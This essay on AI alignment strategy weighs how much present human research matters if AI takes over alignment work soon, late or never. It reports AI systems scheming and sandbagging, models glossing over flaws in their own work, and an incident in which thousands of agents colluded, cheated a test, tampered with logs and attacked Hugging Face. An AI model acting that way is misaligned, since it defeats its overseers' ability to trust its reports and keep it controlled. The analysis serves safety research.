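# Where present human alignment work matters most: worlds with a long, short or missing window for automating it

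## What the window is, and how it can be long, short or missing

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It includes training methods meant to instil the intended behaviour, tests for unintended behaviour, tools for examining what happens inside a model, and theory about why trained systems end up with the aims they have. "Alignment" here refers to a system's motives. An aligned system can still be too weak to do its job, or it can be aligned with a scammer, as the AI news outlet Transformer points out in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* The field is small. Transformer gives an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers working on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025.

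The leading developers expect AI systems to take over much of alignment research. If they do, AI may later reach the same or better results faster, which makes it hard to say what human researchers should work on in the meantime. The answer depends a good deal on the safe-automation window ("the window" for short), the period in which AI systems can do alignment research at expert level and people can still safely use them for it. If the window is long, AI systems could do far more of this research than humans did before it, but if it is short or missing, most or all of the research available will be human work.

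One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum posting of an early proposal for automating alignment research, called weak AI systems that help with alignment a major reason why the commenter's own work might not matter in the long term. But the commenter also thought that delegation could fail in a great many ways, so it was important to do alignment research in advance.

### Why developers plan to hand the work over

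OpenAI made the plan explicit in 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike discussed this plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He and Sutskever reasoned that existing methods depend on people supervising the AI, and that people won't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team later collapsed. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic and still thinks that building a trusted AI that matches human alignment researchers is much easier than aligning a superhuman system directly.

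Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, capable AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the safety loop, safe access to capable AI helps people handle the next generation. If the capabilities loop runs on fast AI labour while the safety loop still depends on scarce, slow human labour, humans will probably run out of time, unless the remaining problem is small or developers hold back.

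He also argues that aiming for an "alignment MVP" gives up nothing in principle and may be the only route that works. An alignment MVP (minimum viable product, the simplest version that does the job), an idea Leike proposed in 2022, is AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. If humans could work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence, they could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, and use it for the remaining work. But humans might manage the MVP and never manage the superintelligence unaided. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that developers can tell a real MVP from a system that merely looks like one.

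An alignment MVP can still involve humans. Carlsmith distinguishes it from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research. Before that point, humans might let an automated process run and step in only when they see a problem.

### The two ends

The window opens when an alignment MVP exists, and will probably open gradually. Transformer describes a four-level scale of automation from Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, and puts the uses it found, such as AI writing the code for an experiment, running it and plotting the results, on the lowest level. The window may also open at different times for different kinds of research. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They can judge some tasks by a metric, "normal science" by experiments, predictions and proofs that others can check, and conceptual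 research mostly by argument, where humanity's record of reaching agreement is much weaker. He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, and hopes to automate that part early and use it to make the conceptual part safer to automate. The window could then open for experiments on training methods before it opens for questions about what a superhuman system would want.

The window closes when people can no longer safely use the systems available to them. When that happens depends on the precautions as well as on the AI. A system too dangerous to run with free access to the internet may still do useful work in a sealed environment under constant monitoring. A developer can also keep using an older, safer model after a more dangerous one exists, at least until someone else deploys the dangerous one without adequate precautions.

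The length of the window is a separate question from when advanced AI arrives. If progress stalls until 2045, and a new training method then takes AI within a few weeks from mediocre research assistant to something nobody can control, there is no window even though advanced AI came late. The window could be long even with an early arrival, for example if AI reaches the level of top alignment researchers in 2027 and a chip shortage or an agreement between governments holds it near that level for five years. A late date does give human researchers more time before the window, but it is a poor guide to how much AI labour they'll get inside it.

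Calendar time is only a rough measure of a window's length. A better measure is how much trustworthy research fits in it, which is roughly the time available multiplied by the number of AI workers, the worth of each relative to a human expert, and the share of them working on alignment. If Transformer's headcounts stand in for the field, and growth was steady from 100 people to 600 over seven years, the field would have put in about 2,500 researcher-years. Fifty thousand AI workers, each worth one human expert, would match that in 18 days and do ten times as much in six months. One thousand such workers would need two and a half years just to match it. Real research wouldn't scale this smoothly, because experiments take computing power and time, later ideas depend on earlier ones, and thousands of copies of one model would probably miss the same things. Even so, half a year could be a long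 window by this measure if there are many AI workers, and two years could be a short one if there are few.

### Four ways to have no usable window

A dangerous system may arrive abruptly. If a single training run, or a few weeks of AI-driven improvement, takes a developer from systems that can't do expert alignment research to systems that nobody can safely use, there is almost no window for automating that research.

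Progress may also be gradual but come in the wrong order, with research skill arriving alongside dangerous skill or after it. Carlsmith is more optimistic. He thinks that AI systems capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of top-human alignment research, partly because rogue systems would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for themselves. If so, somebody would probably have AI at least capable of serving as an alignment MVP for some period before a catastrophe. This is a reason to doubt that research skill comes much later than dangerous skill, but it doesn't show that research skill comes comfortably earlier. Transformer describes such a gap as a "sweet spot", in which models are better at beneficial things than at harmful ones, and doubts that the real world has one, since the same coding and language skills serve both. Carlsmith's own sorting of research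 by how people judge it gives a further reason for worry. Developers can easily train AI to break into computers because success is clearly defined, but good judgement about an alignment proposal has no such clear criterion. Training may therefore produce excellent hackers before it produces sound alignment researchers.

The window can also be missing because AI labour exists but nobody can trust it. The worst version is scheming, in which an AI strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming system might sabotage the research it hands over, or withhold its best work, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith sees three ways to cope: scheming might not arise by default in the systems people want to use, developers might detect and prevent it, or they might get safe, excellent research even from schemers. He finds the last option quite scary and thinks it would probably require strong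 methods for judging the research itself.

A model's work can be untrustworthy even if the model isn't scheming, though. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that training discourages models from pointing out flaws in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward. Users of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, found that it passed over glaring problems that it identified immediately when asked. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what would be good enough. Without such a test, a developer could have an alignment MVP and not know it, or wrongly believe it had one.

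Finally, developers may have AI labour that is both capable and trustworthy but use it for something other than alignment. An AI that can run alignment experiments can also run experiments on making AI more powerful, and a company in a race has an obvious reason to prioritise those. Carlsmith lists compute, staff, money and leadership attention as things a developer might fail to invest, and he admits he has no fancy answer to such practical failures. Unlike the other ways of losing the window, this one is a choice, since developers could avoid it without any scientific discovery if they were willing to give alignment a large share of their AI labour for long enough.

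### Three kinds of world

These possibilities give three kinds of future. In a long-window world, AI labour on alignment eventually far exceeds all the human labour before it, while people can still use the systems safely. In a short-window world, AI labour helps only briefly. It can apply and extend the work humans have prepared, and perhaps fill some gaps, but it can't rebuild the field from scratch. In a no-window world, that help never comes, for any of the four reasons above, and people have only their own results and whatever weaker AI tools have added.

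The boundaries between these cases are soft, and the same world might have a long window for experimental work and a short one for conceptual work. There is still hope in a world with no window. The alignment problem might be easy enough to solve with a small amount of human labour, or a slow arrival of advanced AI or a sustained global pause might give humans the decades they need. Carlsmith discusses these routes, along with whole brain emulation (running a human mind as software), and thinks it unwise to rely on any of them. He adds that automated research short of an alignment MVP could still produce evidence of danger, and so help persuade people to stop.

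### Where things stand in December 2026

The best public evidence on when the window opens comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 began publishing how much of its AI development is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well people oversee the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and how it allocates its computing power. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company's model, Claude, "led" about 26% of AI development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while humans only supervise. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

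To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation. The ratings therefore come from an AI, and they cover model development in general, of which alignment research is at most a part. Even so, much experimental alignment work consists of the same activities, and other measures moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI's success rate on a test of reproducing published papers' results from their code and data rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the ceiling fifteen months later. This suggests that the window is opening, at least for experimental work, though experiments with automated alignment researchers are a more direct test.

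It is harder to tell whether people can use this labour safely. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and that an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them before they took effect. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and sends roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. This resembles an open window in one respect, because a great deal of AI labour is under some kind of supervision. But AI does nearly all of the supervising, and we can't tell from the number of blocked actions how many bad ones got through.

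Faster progress makes the window close sooner, because it leaves less time between useful systems and dangerous ones. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and found it improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI with some 80% of the current acceleration and sees no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. METR's estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

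A second piece of evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

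How much this jump matters depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The record fits that explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training. The old slope therefore understates how fast the models were improving, and the sevenfold jump overstates the change. This matters for the window because gains from a backlog of human research end once it is used up, whereas acceleration caused by AI could compound. Nobody has a way to convert a level of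 loss into a level of danger, either. Together, the two records suggest that the window is closing faster than it would have a year or two ago, but they don't show when it will close.

Developers could slow this down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies commit to common limits on loss and other measures, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that companies must avoid self-improving AI without human oversight, and pointed out drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

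An incident in July 2026 is the clearest sign that useful and dangerous skills already coexist. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a very hard test of hacking skill, each supposedly working alone. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They formed a hierarchy and assigned jobs, and the agent that had created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more computing budget left. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days researching how to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined an offshoot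 of this effort, an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Those agents divided up a hard problem, built on one another's results and kept going for days, all of which an automated alignment researcher would have to do, but they did it against the people running the test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the systems that determine when the window closes may be ones the public hasn't seen. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. One of the investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. However, the agents left messages and transcripts that people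 could read, and three investigators needed only days to piece together much of what had happened. That kind of oversight still worked in July, though only after the attack.

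## The case for judging present work by short-window and no-window worlds

Nobody knows yet whether the window will be long, short or missing, and the same piece of research is worth very different amounts in the three cases. Suppose a researcher finishes a better test for hidden objectives this year. If there turns out to be no window, it may be the best test anyone has when it matters. If the window is long, AI systems may produce a hundred better ones before anybody needs them. The concentration argument, also called the hedging argument, is about how to choose projects under this uncertainty. It runs as follows:

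1. Where the window is long, AI systems will do far more alignment research than humans did before it opened.
2. They will then supersede most present human work, meaning that they would have produced its results anyway, in time for people to use them. Superseded work adds little.
3. Where the window is missing, human work is all there is, apart from what weaker AI tools have added. Where it is short, human work is a large part of the total.
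4. Short-window and no-window worlds are also more likely to end in catastrophe.
5. Most of the value of present human alignment work therefore lies in those worlds, and researchers should choose projects mainly by how much they would help there.

Someone can think a long window is the most likely outcome and still accept every step of the argument, because it depends on which worlds an extra year of human work would change, and those may be unlikely. Accepting the argument also doesn't mean giving up alignment research. A researcher who accepts it judges a project by what it would be worth if no AI help arrived in time, and gives much less weight to what it would be worth if plenty did.

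The expectation that AI will do most of the work is familiar in the field. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel says he sometimes hears that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before AI becomes dangerous, and that present work is marginal. He suspects that people who say this are short of ideas, but grants that the reasoning has some logic. He also points out that many advocates of pausing AI development seem to share the assumption. They want a pause to give alignment research more time, but few of them think it could last very long, so they must expect research to go faster later than it does now.

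Present alignment work competes with later work by companies as well as by AI systems. If AI becomes powerful gradually, alignment failures will show up in ordinary products, and companies will pay people to fix them whether or not those people worry about catastrophe. They will probably try simple versions of many current ideas, such as using one model to help check another. If dangerous AI arrives abruptly, companies won't have this period to fix failures, and the people who worried in advance will have done a much larger share of the relevant research.

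A short window is linked to danger because the rapid progress that shortens it also weakens other defences against an AI takeover. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that the most workable of these defences use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones. The weaker models supply training signals, monitor behaviour, harden important computer systems against attack and contribute to alignment research. If capabilities rise quickly, the trusted models soon fall too far behind to do these jobs well, and people have less time to react.

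### Two early papers on when to do the work

This reasoning predates any AI that could do research. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good if it is spent on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He thought the main reason to wait was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how to deal with it.

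Ord imagined somebody who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI wasn't the most important risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the work anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because people would by then have built better tools. This is an early form of the idea of superseded work, with future human researchers rather than AI doing the later work.

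But Ord recommended spending the following decade largely on choosing the right direction, building skills and recruiting people, rather than concentrating on the most urgent scenarios. He suggested leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He thought an hour of early recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of work later. This advice made sense if there was time, and Ord expected 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI, based on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

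A year later Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered the possibility that there wasn't time. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, observed that many people will be able to work on risks that arrive late, but only those working now can do anything about risks that arrive early. Present researchers therefore contribute a much larger share of all the effort that will ever go into the early risks. If each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, their work on early risks adds more than the same work on late ones.

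He put this into a model that compares two problems. In the "AI-soon" problem, people must deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years. In the "AI-later" problem, they must do so 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work on AI-soon (S), relative to AI-later (L), is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total work done on it by the time people need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues, whose median answers were that AI-soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI-later, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to AI-soon, and that AI-later would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so on these estimates extra work on AI-soon was about three times as valuable as extra work on AI-later.

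The ratio ranges from about 0.12, using the lowest estimate anyone gave for each factor, to about 150, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, so a 1% increase in the total today still leaves it 1% higher when the problem arrives. In that model, crowding no longer reduces the value of work on AI-later, which is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on AI-soon. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models and concluded only weakly that people should pay more attention to AI-soon.

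He also had a less mathematical reason to expect neglect. If someone gives AI-soon a 1% chance, then in most of the other 99% of cases the chance will seem in hindsight to have been practically zero. It is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on something that will most likely look like a waste of time afterwards. The same applies to preparing for a missing window, since anyone who prepares and then gets five years of excellent AI research will look rather foolish.

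The concentration argument uses Cotton-Barratt's first model but changes what goes into r. In the 2015 model, the extra work on the later problem came from more years and more human researchers, and his colleagues' median guess was a factor of ten. If AI systems do the later work, the factor could be a hundred or far more. The argument also sorts futures by the length of the window instead of by date, and 2026 is more than halfway through the period that Cotton-Barratt called "soon".

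### An invented example with three worlds

Cotton-Barratt divides by the total amount of work because people are so unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose that solving it might take anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the amount needed. The range contains about ten doublings, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, as does going from 50,000 to 100,000. Economists would call these logarithmic returns. One more researcher-year adds value in inverse proportion to the work already done, so it is worth a hundred times as much when the total is 200 as when it is 20,000.

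In an invented example, the probabilities of a long-window, short-window and no-window world are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Later AI labour amounts to 100 times all human work in the long-window world, 3 times in the short-window world and nothing in the no-window world. If human work counts as 1, total work in each world is 1 plus the later AI labour. The expected value of a little more human work in each world is that world's probability divided by its total work.

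| World | Probability | Later AI labour | Value of extra human work | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long window | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 ÷ 101 = 0.005 | 2% |
| Short window | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075 | 27% |
| No window | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2 | 71% |

Most of the value comes from the least likely world and almost none from the most likely one, which can reverse a choice between projects. Suppose two projects add the same amount of useful work, but one is usable only in the long-window world and the other only in the no-window world. Judged by probability alone, the long-window project looks two and a half times as good. Counting later AI labour makes the no-window project worth about 40 times as much as the long-window one.

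The exact probabilities matter little. If the other two worlds keep their relative odds, a long window would have to be more than 98% likely to account for half the value. If later AI labour in the long-window world were only 10 times human work, rather than 100, that world's share would rise from 2% to 14%, and the other two would still account for most of the value.

The concentration depends mostly on the assumption about returns. If every unit of research added the same amount however much there already was, there would be no concentration, and the shares would equal the probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If returns diminished more gently than in the logarithmic case, with the value of an extra unit inversely proportional to the square root of the total, the shares would be about 12%, 38% and 50%. Cotton-Barratt warned in an appendix that the logarithmic assumption was doing "quite a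 bit of work" and that a different rate could substantially change the conclusions.

The formula is a reasonable default for a problem of unknown difficulty, but it describes some kinds of research poorly. A field can stay stuck until someone has an idea that makes all later work more productive, so early work can matter more than its share of the total effort. The formula also treats human and AI research as interchangeable, so that only their sum matters. Gietelink Oldenziel calls this the additive model and contrasts it with a multiplicative one, in which human understanding determines how much use people can make of AI labour. If the multiplicative model is closer to the truth, the 2% for the long-window world is much too low.

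The 71% for the no-window world may be too high for another reason. Logarithmic returns imply that an extra year of human work has a decent chance of deciding the outcome even when the total is small. But if the problem is certain to take ten times more work than humans can do unaided, an extra human year achieves nothing in a world without AI help, however scarce such years are. The example doesn't settle whether the most dangerous worlds respond to effort, because it treats all the worlds as equally dangerous. Its result comes entirely from the scarcity of other work in two of them, so anyone who sees greater danger as a further reason to concentrate on those two has to add it separately.

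### A discount of a half or of nine tenths

Ord later did a similar calculation with two outcomes instead of three. He was responding to a proposal that AI strategy researchers should put off questions nobody needs answered until AI has multiplied research capacity about a hundredfold. These included much of the work on aligning superintelligent AI, unless someone had a specific reason to think it urgent.

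Ord supposed that there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on some topic as people can do now, and a 50% chance that it will add almost nothing. Present work keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value is about half of what it would be if no AI help were coming. If the chance of overwhelming AI help is 90%, present work keeps about a tenth of its value.

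Ord considered this an important factor in choosing a topic, but not a reason to rule topics out. One person's best project in one area is often more than twice as good as their best project in another, so a discount of a half often won't change the ranking. A tenfold discount is much harder to overcome, but he thought few topics deserved one. The people who need the AI labour may not have access to it, or may need the answers early because new ideas take time to spread. AI may also become excellent at engineering well before it becomes good at conceptual or philosophical work.

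Ord's 50% case seems to fit much alignment research better than his 90% case, because people need at least some of the answers before they can trust the AI that would supply the rest, and because the window may fail in any of the four ways described earlier. A probability above 90% may be reasonable for questions nobody needs answered until long after AI has made the answers easy to find, which seems true of how to divide up distant galaxies. Somebody living before the industrial revolution could likewise have safely predicted that people would have far more capacity for thinking about space travel before anyone went to the Moon.

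Ord's calculation uses the same arithmetic as the concentration argument, although he ends up with only a modest discount. In his 50% case, about 99% of the value that survives the discount comes from the possibility that AI help never arrives. Even in his 90% case, about 92% of it does. A researcher deciding whether to work on alignment at all might apply the modest discount and carry on, but should then design the project almost entirely for the case in which AI help doesn't come.

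Ord accepts that conditioning on such worlds is technically the right procedure. In practice, he suggests carrying out a project as though not much advanced AI advice will be available by the time it matters. He finds this harder to do when first choosing what to work on, because a researcher then has to compare whole topics across worlds that differ in many other ways. For example, a world where AI help doesn't arrive may also be one where a single company is racing ahead in secret, and that affects which projects anyone could use.

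### Reasons to expect more leverage in these worlds

So far the argument has depended on how much other work there will be. Its supporters give other reasons to think that leverage, meaning how much a unit of effort achieves, is higher in short-window and no-window worlds. They usually frame these reasons in terms of "timelines" (the time until AI reaches some transformative level) and argue for acting as though timelines are short.

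Forethought gives reasons to expect that if advanced AI arrives early, the window will also tend to be short. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software improvements can take effect quickly, and AI will probably automate them first. An early acceleration would therefore tend to be fast, leaving limited time to use human-level AI labour before something far more powerful existed. If progress needs new factories, or if each improvement is harder to find, advanced AI will tend to arrive later and leave people more time to use it.

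The simplest consideration is neglectedness. If transformative AI arrives in two years, few people will have had the chance to work on its safety, so each of them contributes a larger share. If it takes fifteen years, governments and many more companies will probably have become involved. This is Cotton-Barratt's point again, and it largely repeats what the three-world example already includes, so dividing by total work and then adding a bonus for neglectedness counts the same thing twice.

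Worlds with short timelines are also easier to predict. In *Timelines to what?*, the forum writer tlevin (2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research with several arguments for giving short timelines extra weight, including that people can aim their efforts more precisely. If timelines are short, people probably already know which companies and countries will build the systems, roughly which methods they'll use and which politicians will be in office. A researcher planning for 2040 has to guess at all of this. The advantage doesn't extend to every world without a window, because hardly anything can be predicted now about a late but abrupt arrival, such as the 2045 case described earlier.

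Another argument is firefighting, which means going where the danger is. If someone thinks the overall risk of catastrophe is fairly low, much of that risk may lie in futures where AI arrives unusually early. The typical catastrophe might then happen on a timeline shorter than four fifths of those the person considers possible. By this reasoning, someone whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe should prepare for that timeline rather than the typical one. Some supporters go further and hold that riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work, though this depends on how high they think the risk is and which kinds of work they mean. People who think catastrophe is very likely, by contrast, may do better to concentrate on the few futures where success is realistic, which could be the slower ones.

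Supporters also appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping choices open. People who prepare for an early arrival can turn to slower projects if it doesn't happen, but those who wrongly prepare for a late arrival get no second chance. The same reasoning favours preparing for a missing window, since work that suits a long window can often wait until the window opens. But some slow work has to start early, such as building a research community, which takes years and can't be rushed at the end. Forethought also notes that delaying some long-timeline work has drawbacks.

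To see how much leverage might matter, tlevin started from Greenblatt's rough estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. In those estimates, about 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Tlevin then assumed that, compared with effort in the two middle periods, effort before 2029 is three times as effective and effort after 2036 is a third as effective. With those weights, the share before 2029 rises from 15% to 44%, and the share after 2036 falls from 40% to 13%.

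The change is large enough to alter real decisions. In tlevin's example, someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy that would make them 40% more effective each year afterwards. The degree is worth taking when judged by when the important decisions fall, but not after the adjustment for leverage, because the student would spend the most valuable years in class. The weights are very uncertain. They come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin admits they could be "totally wrong".

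Forethought disputes the general claim that short timelines offer more leverage, mainly because longer timelines give people time to build up resources and understanding, and because the value of a future without an AI takeover also varies with the timeline. But it concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. It thinks people doing the work directly should favour the shorter end of that range. It favours the longer end for funding, partly because funders might then be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. The case for focusing on short timelines is therefore among the strongest for alignment researchers, but donors may have reason to act differently.

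### Applying the discount evenly

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* that if later AI help reduces the value of present work, it should do the same for every kind of research that AI could take over. He works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. People often tell him that this research makes less difference than alignment research, because if alignment succeeds, aligned AI can do the s-risk research, and if it fails, there is little hope of influencing the future.

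DiGiovanni replies that AI companies also plan to hand alignment research over to AI, arguably including its hardest parts. He describes two beliefs that seem reasonably common among alignment researchers. One is that aligning models on tasks humans can evaluate isn't very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to make their products useful. The other is that models that only make predictions and don't act on their own could help with harder tasks at little risk of a takeover. Anyone who holds both beliefs should expect AI to make a lot of present alignment work obsolete, so it would be inconsistent for them to discount s-risk research heavily and still count their own work at full value. One person who replied to DiGiovanni said they already discount alignment work for this reason.

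The same rule can discount the two fields by different amounts, because the discount depends on the chance that AI help comes before people need the results. That chance is good for research that can wait until trustworthy AI exists. It is lower for the alignment research needed to make AI trustworthy, so that research keeps more of its value. DiGiovanni himself thinks that alignment work is probably more likely to make a difference to its own problem than s-risk work is, but that people exaggerate the gap. He adds that some non-technical work, such as easing the race between AI companies, seems hard to hand to AI.

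He also gives reasons for humans to do some of the research even if they expect AI to take over. People need practice at alignment research to recognise good work when an AI produces it, and to provide examples for training the AI. Learning how hard the problem is can also help them decide whether to deploy certain systems at all. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, mistakes in the initial human work could carry through the whole sequence. All of these reasons apply when the window is long, the case in which the concentration argument gives present work almost no value.

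## The case that present work keeps its value when the window is long

In the three-world example, the long-window world got only 2% of the value, on the assumption that human and AI research are interchangeable. But people may be able to do work now that makes later AI research more useful. The residual value of present human work is what it still adds in a long-window world.

In the example, suppose the probabilities and amounts of AI labour stay the same, but 1% more human work now makes all later AI labour 0.1% more useful, perhaps because people direct it better. The long-window share of the total value then rises from 2% to about 15%. If 1% more human work makes later AI labour a full 1% more useful, the shares match the probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

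Nobody has measured this effect, and it must vary a great deal between kinds of work. A small improvement to one of today's training methods probably won't help AI researchers five years later, but a test that can tell an honest AI researcher from a dishonest one might help a lot.

### Building the first AI researchers

Humans have to build a trustworthy alignment MVP before AI can take over alignment research. For example, if a developer needs a way to catch models that quietly sabotage experiments, humans have to produce a version good enough to use on the first AI researchers, even if those researchers later build a much better one.

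Some worlds have a long window because of the human alignment work that came before it. This work is easy to undervalue when looking only at long-window worlds, since somebody in those worlds has already succeeded. A table with fixed probabilities also leaves out this benefit.

A commenter on Leike's MVP proposal thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing alignment research directly. The commenter's best argument for direct work was that if alignment research is what people most need to automate, doing a lot of it is a great way to learn how. But the commenter added that researchers should spend a significant fraction of their time on automation itself. Without that condition, the argument would justify almost anything alignment researchers already do.

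Human researchers can also supply problems, benchmarks and training data, which alignment research mostly lacks. For example, a developer could use a collection of alignment papers with known mistakes to measure how often a model reports the flaws it finds, and could also train models on it. Later AI systems could build a larger collection, but the developer needs a trustworthy one before relying on those systems' judgement.

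### Unfinished agendas as instructions for AI

Some alignment research is unlikely to have practical use for decades if it proceeds at human speed. One example is agent foundations, the theory of what it means for an ideal reasoner to have goals, form beliefs and make decisions. Such research looks like a poor use of time if dangerous AI may be only a few years away.

The forum writer Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that long-horizon research can be worth doing even if capable AI researchers arrive soon, because humans don't have to finish it. People will need to tell those AIs what to work on, and they can do this well only for directions that someone already understands fairly well. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could serve as a prompt. Without one, people will have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to pursue.

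Nesov's argument for slow research applies even if advanced AI arrives soon, unlike the common defense that AI might take decades. He wants researchers to make as much partial progress as possible in the years, or even months, before AI takes off. He thinks this matters mostly for agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability, which examines what happens inside models, and AI control, which limits the harm an untrustworthy model can do, are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

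Charbel-Raphaël, who commented on the essay, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would probably help a future AI researcher more than nothing. But he guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful, and it takes time away from monitoring existing systems and from governance. He also doubted that agent foundations was the right direction. If it is badly flawed, handing it to AI could entrench bad ideas, so it might be better to hand over less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification. He suspected motivated reasoning too, since theorists have an obvious reason to like Nesov's conclusion.

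The tenfold figure is only a guess, but both the value of present work and the risk of entrenchment depend heavily on how well the AI can judge research directions. An AI with excellent judgement would abandon a bad agenda, but it would also need less help finding a good one. An AI with strong technical skill and poor judgement might follow a good or a bad agenda for a long time. So a good agenda helps most, and a bad one does the most harm, when the AI's technical skill exceeds its judgement.

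There is some reason to expect that combination. Researcher David Demitri Africa thinks AI can help people brainstorm ways to turn an informal concern into mathematics, but can't yet replace human judgement about whether the mathematics captures the right concern. He thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. Such forecasts go out of date quickly, and experiments can test more directly whether human ideas improve automated researchers' results.

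An agenda also has to reach the people who direct the AI. In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, one commenter argued that AI companies' leaders, or AI systems they defer to, will choose what their AI workforce studies. The commenter concluded that researchers should build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their agenda would help, because otherwise their effort will probably be wasted. Another replied that no company stays far ahead for long, so outsiders will be able to buy access to nearly the best models and use them to study whatever they like.

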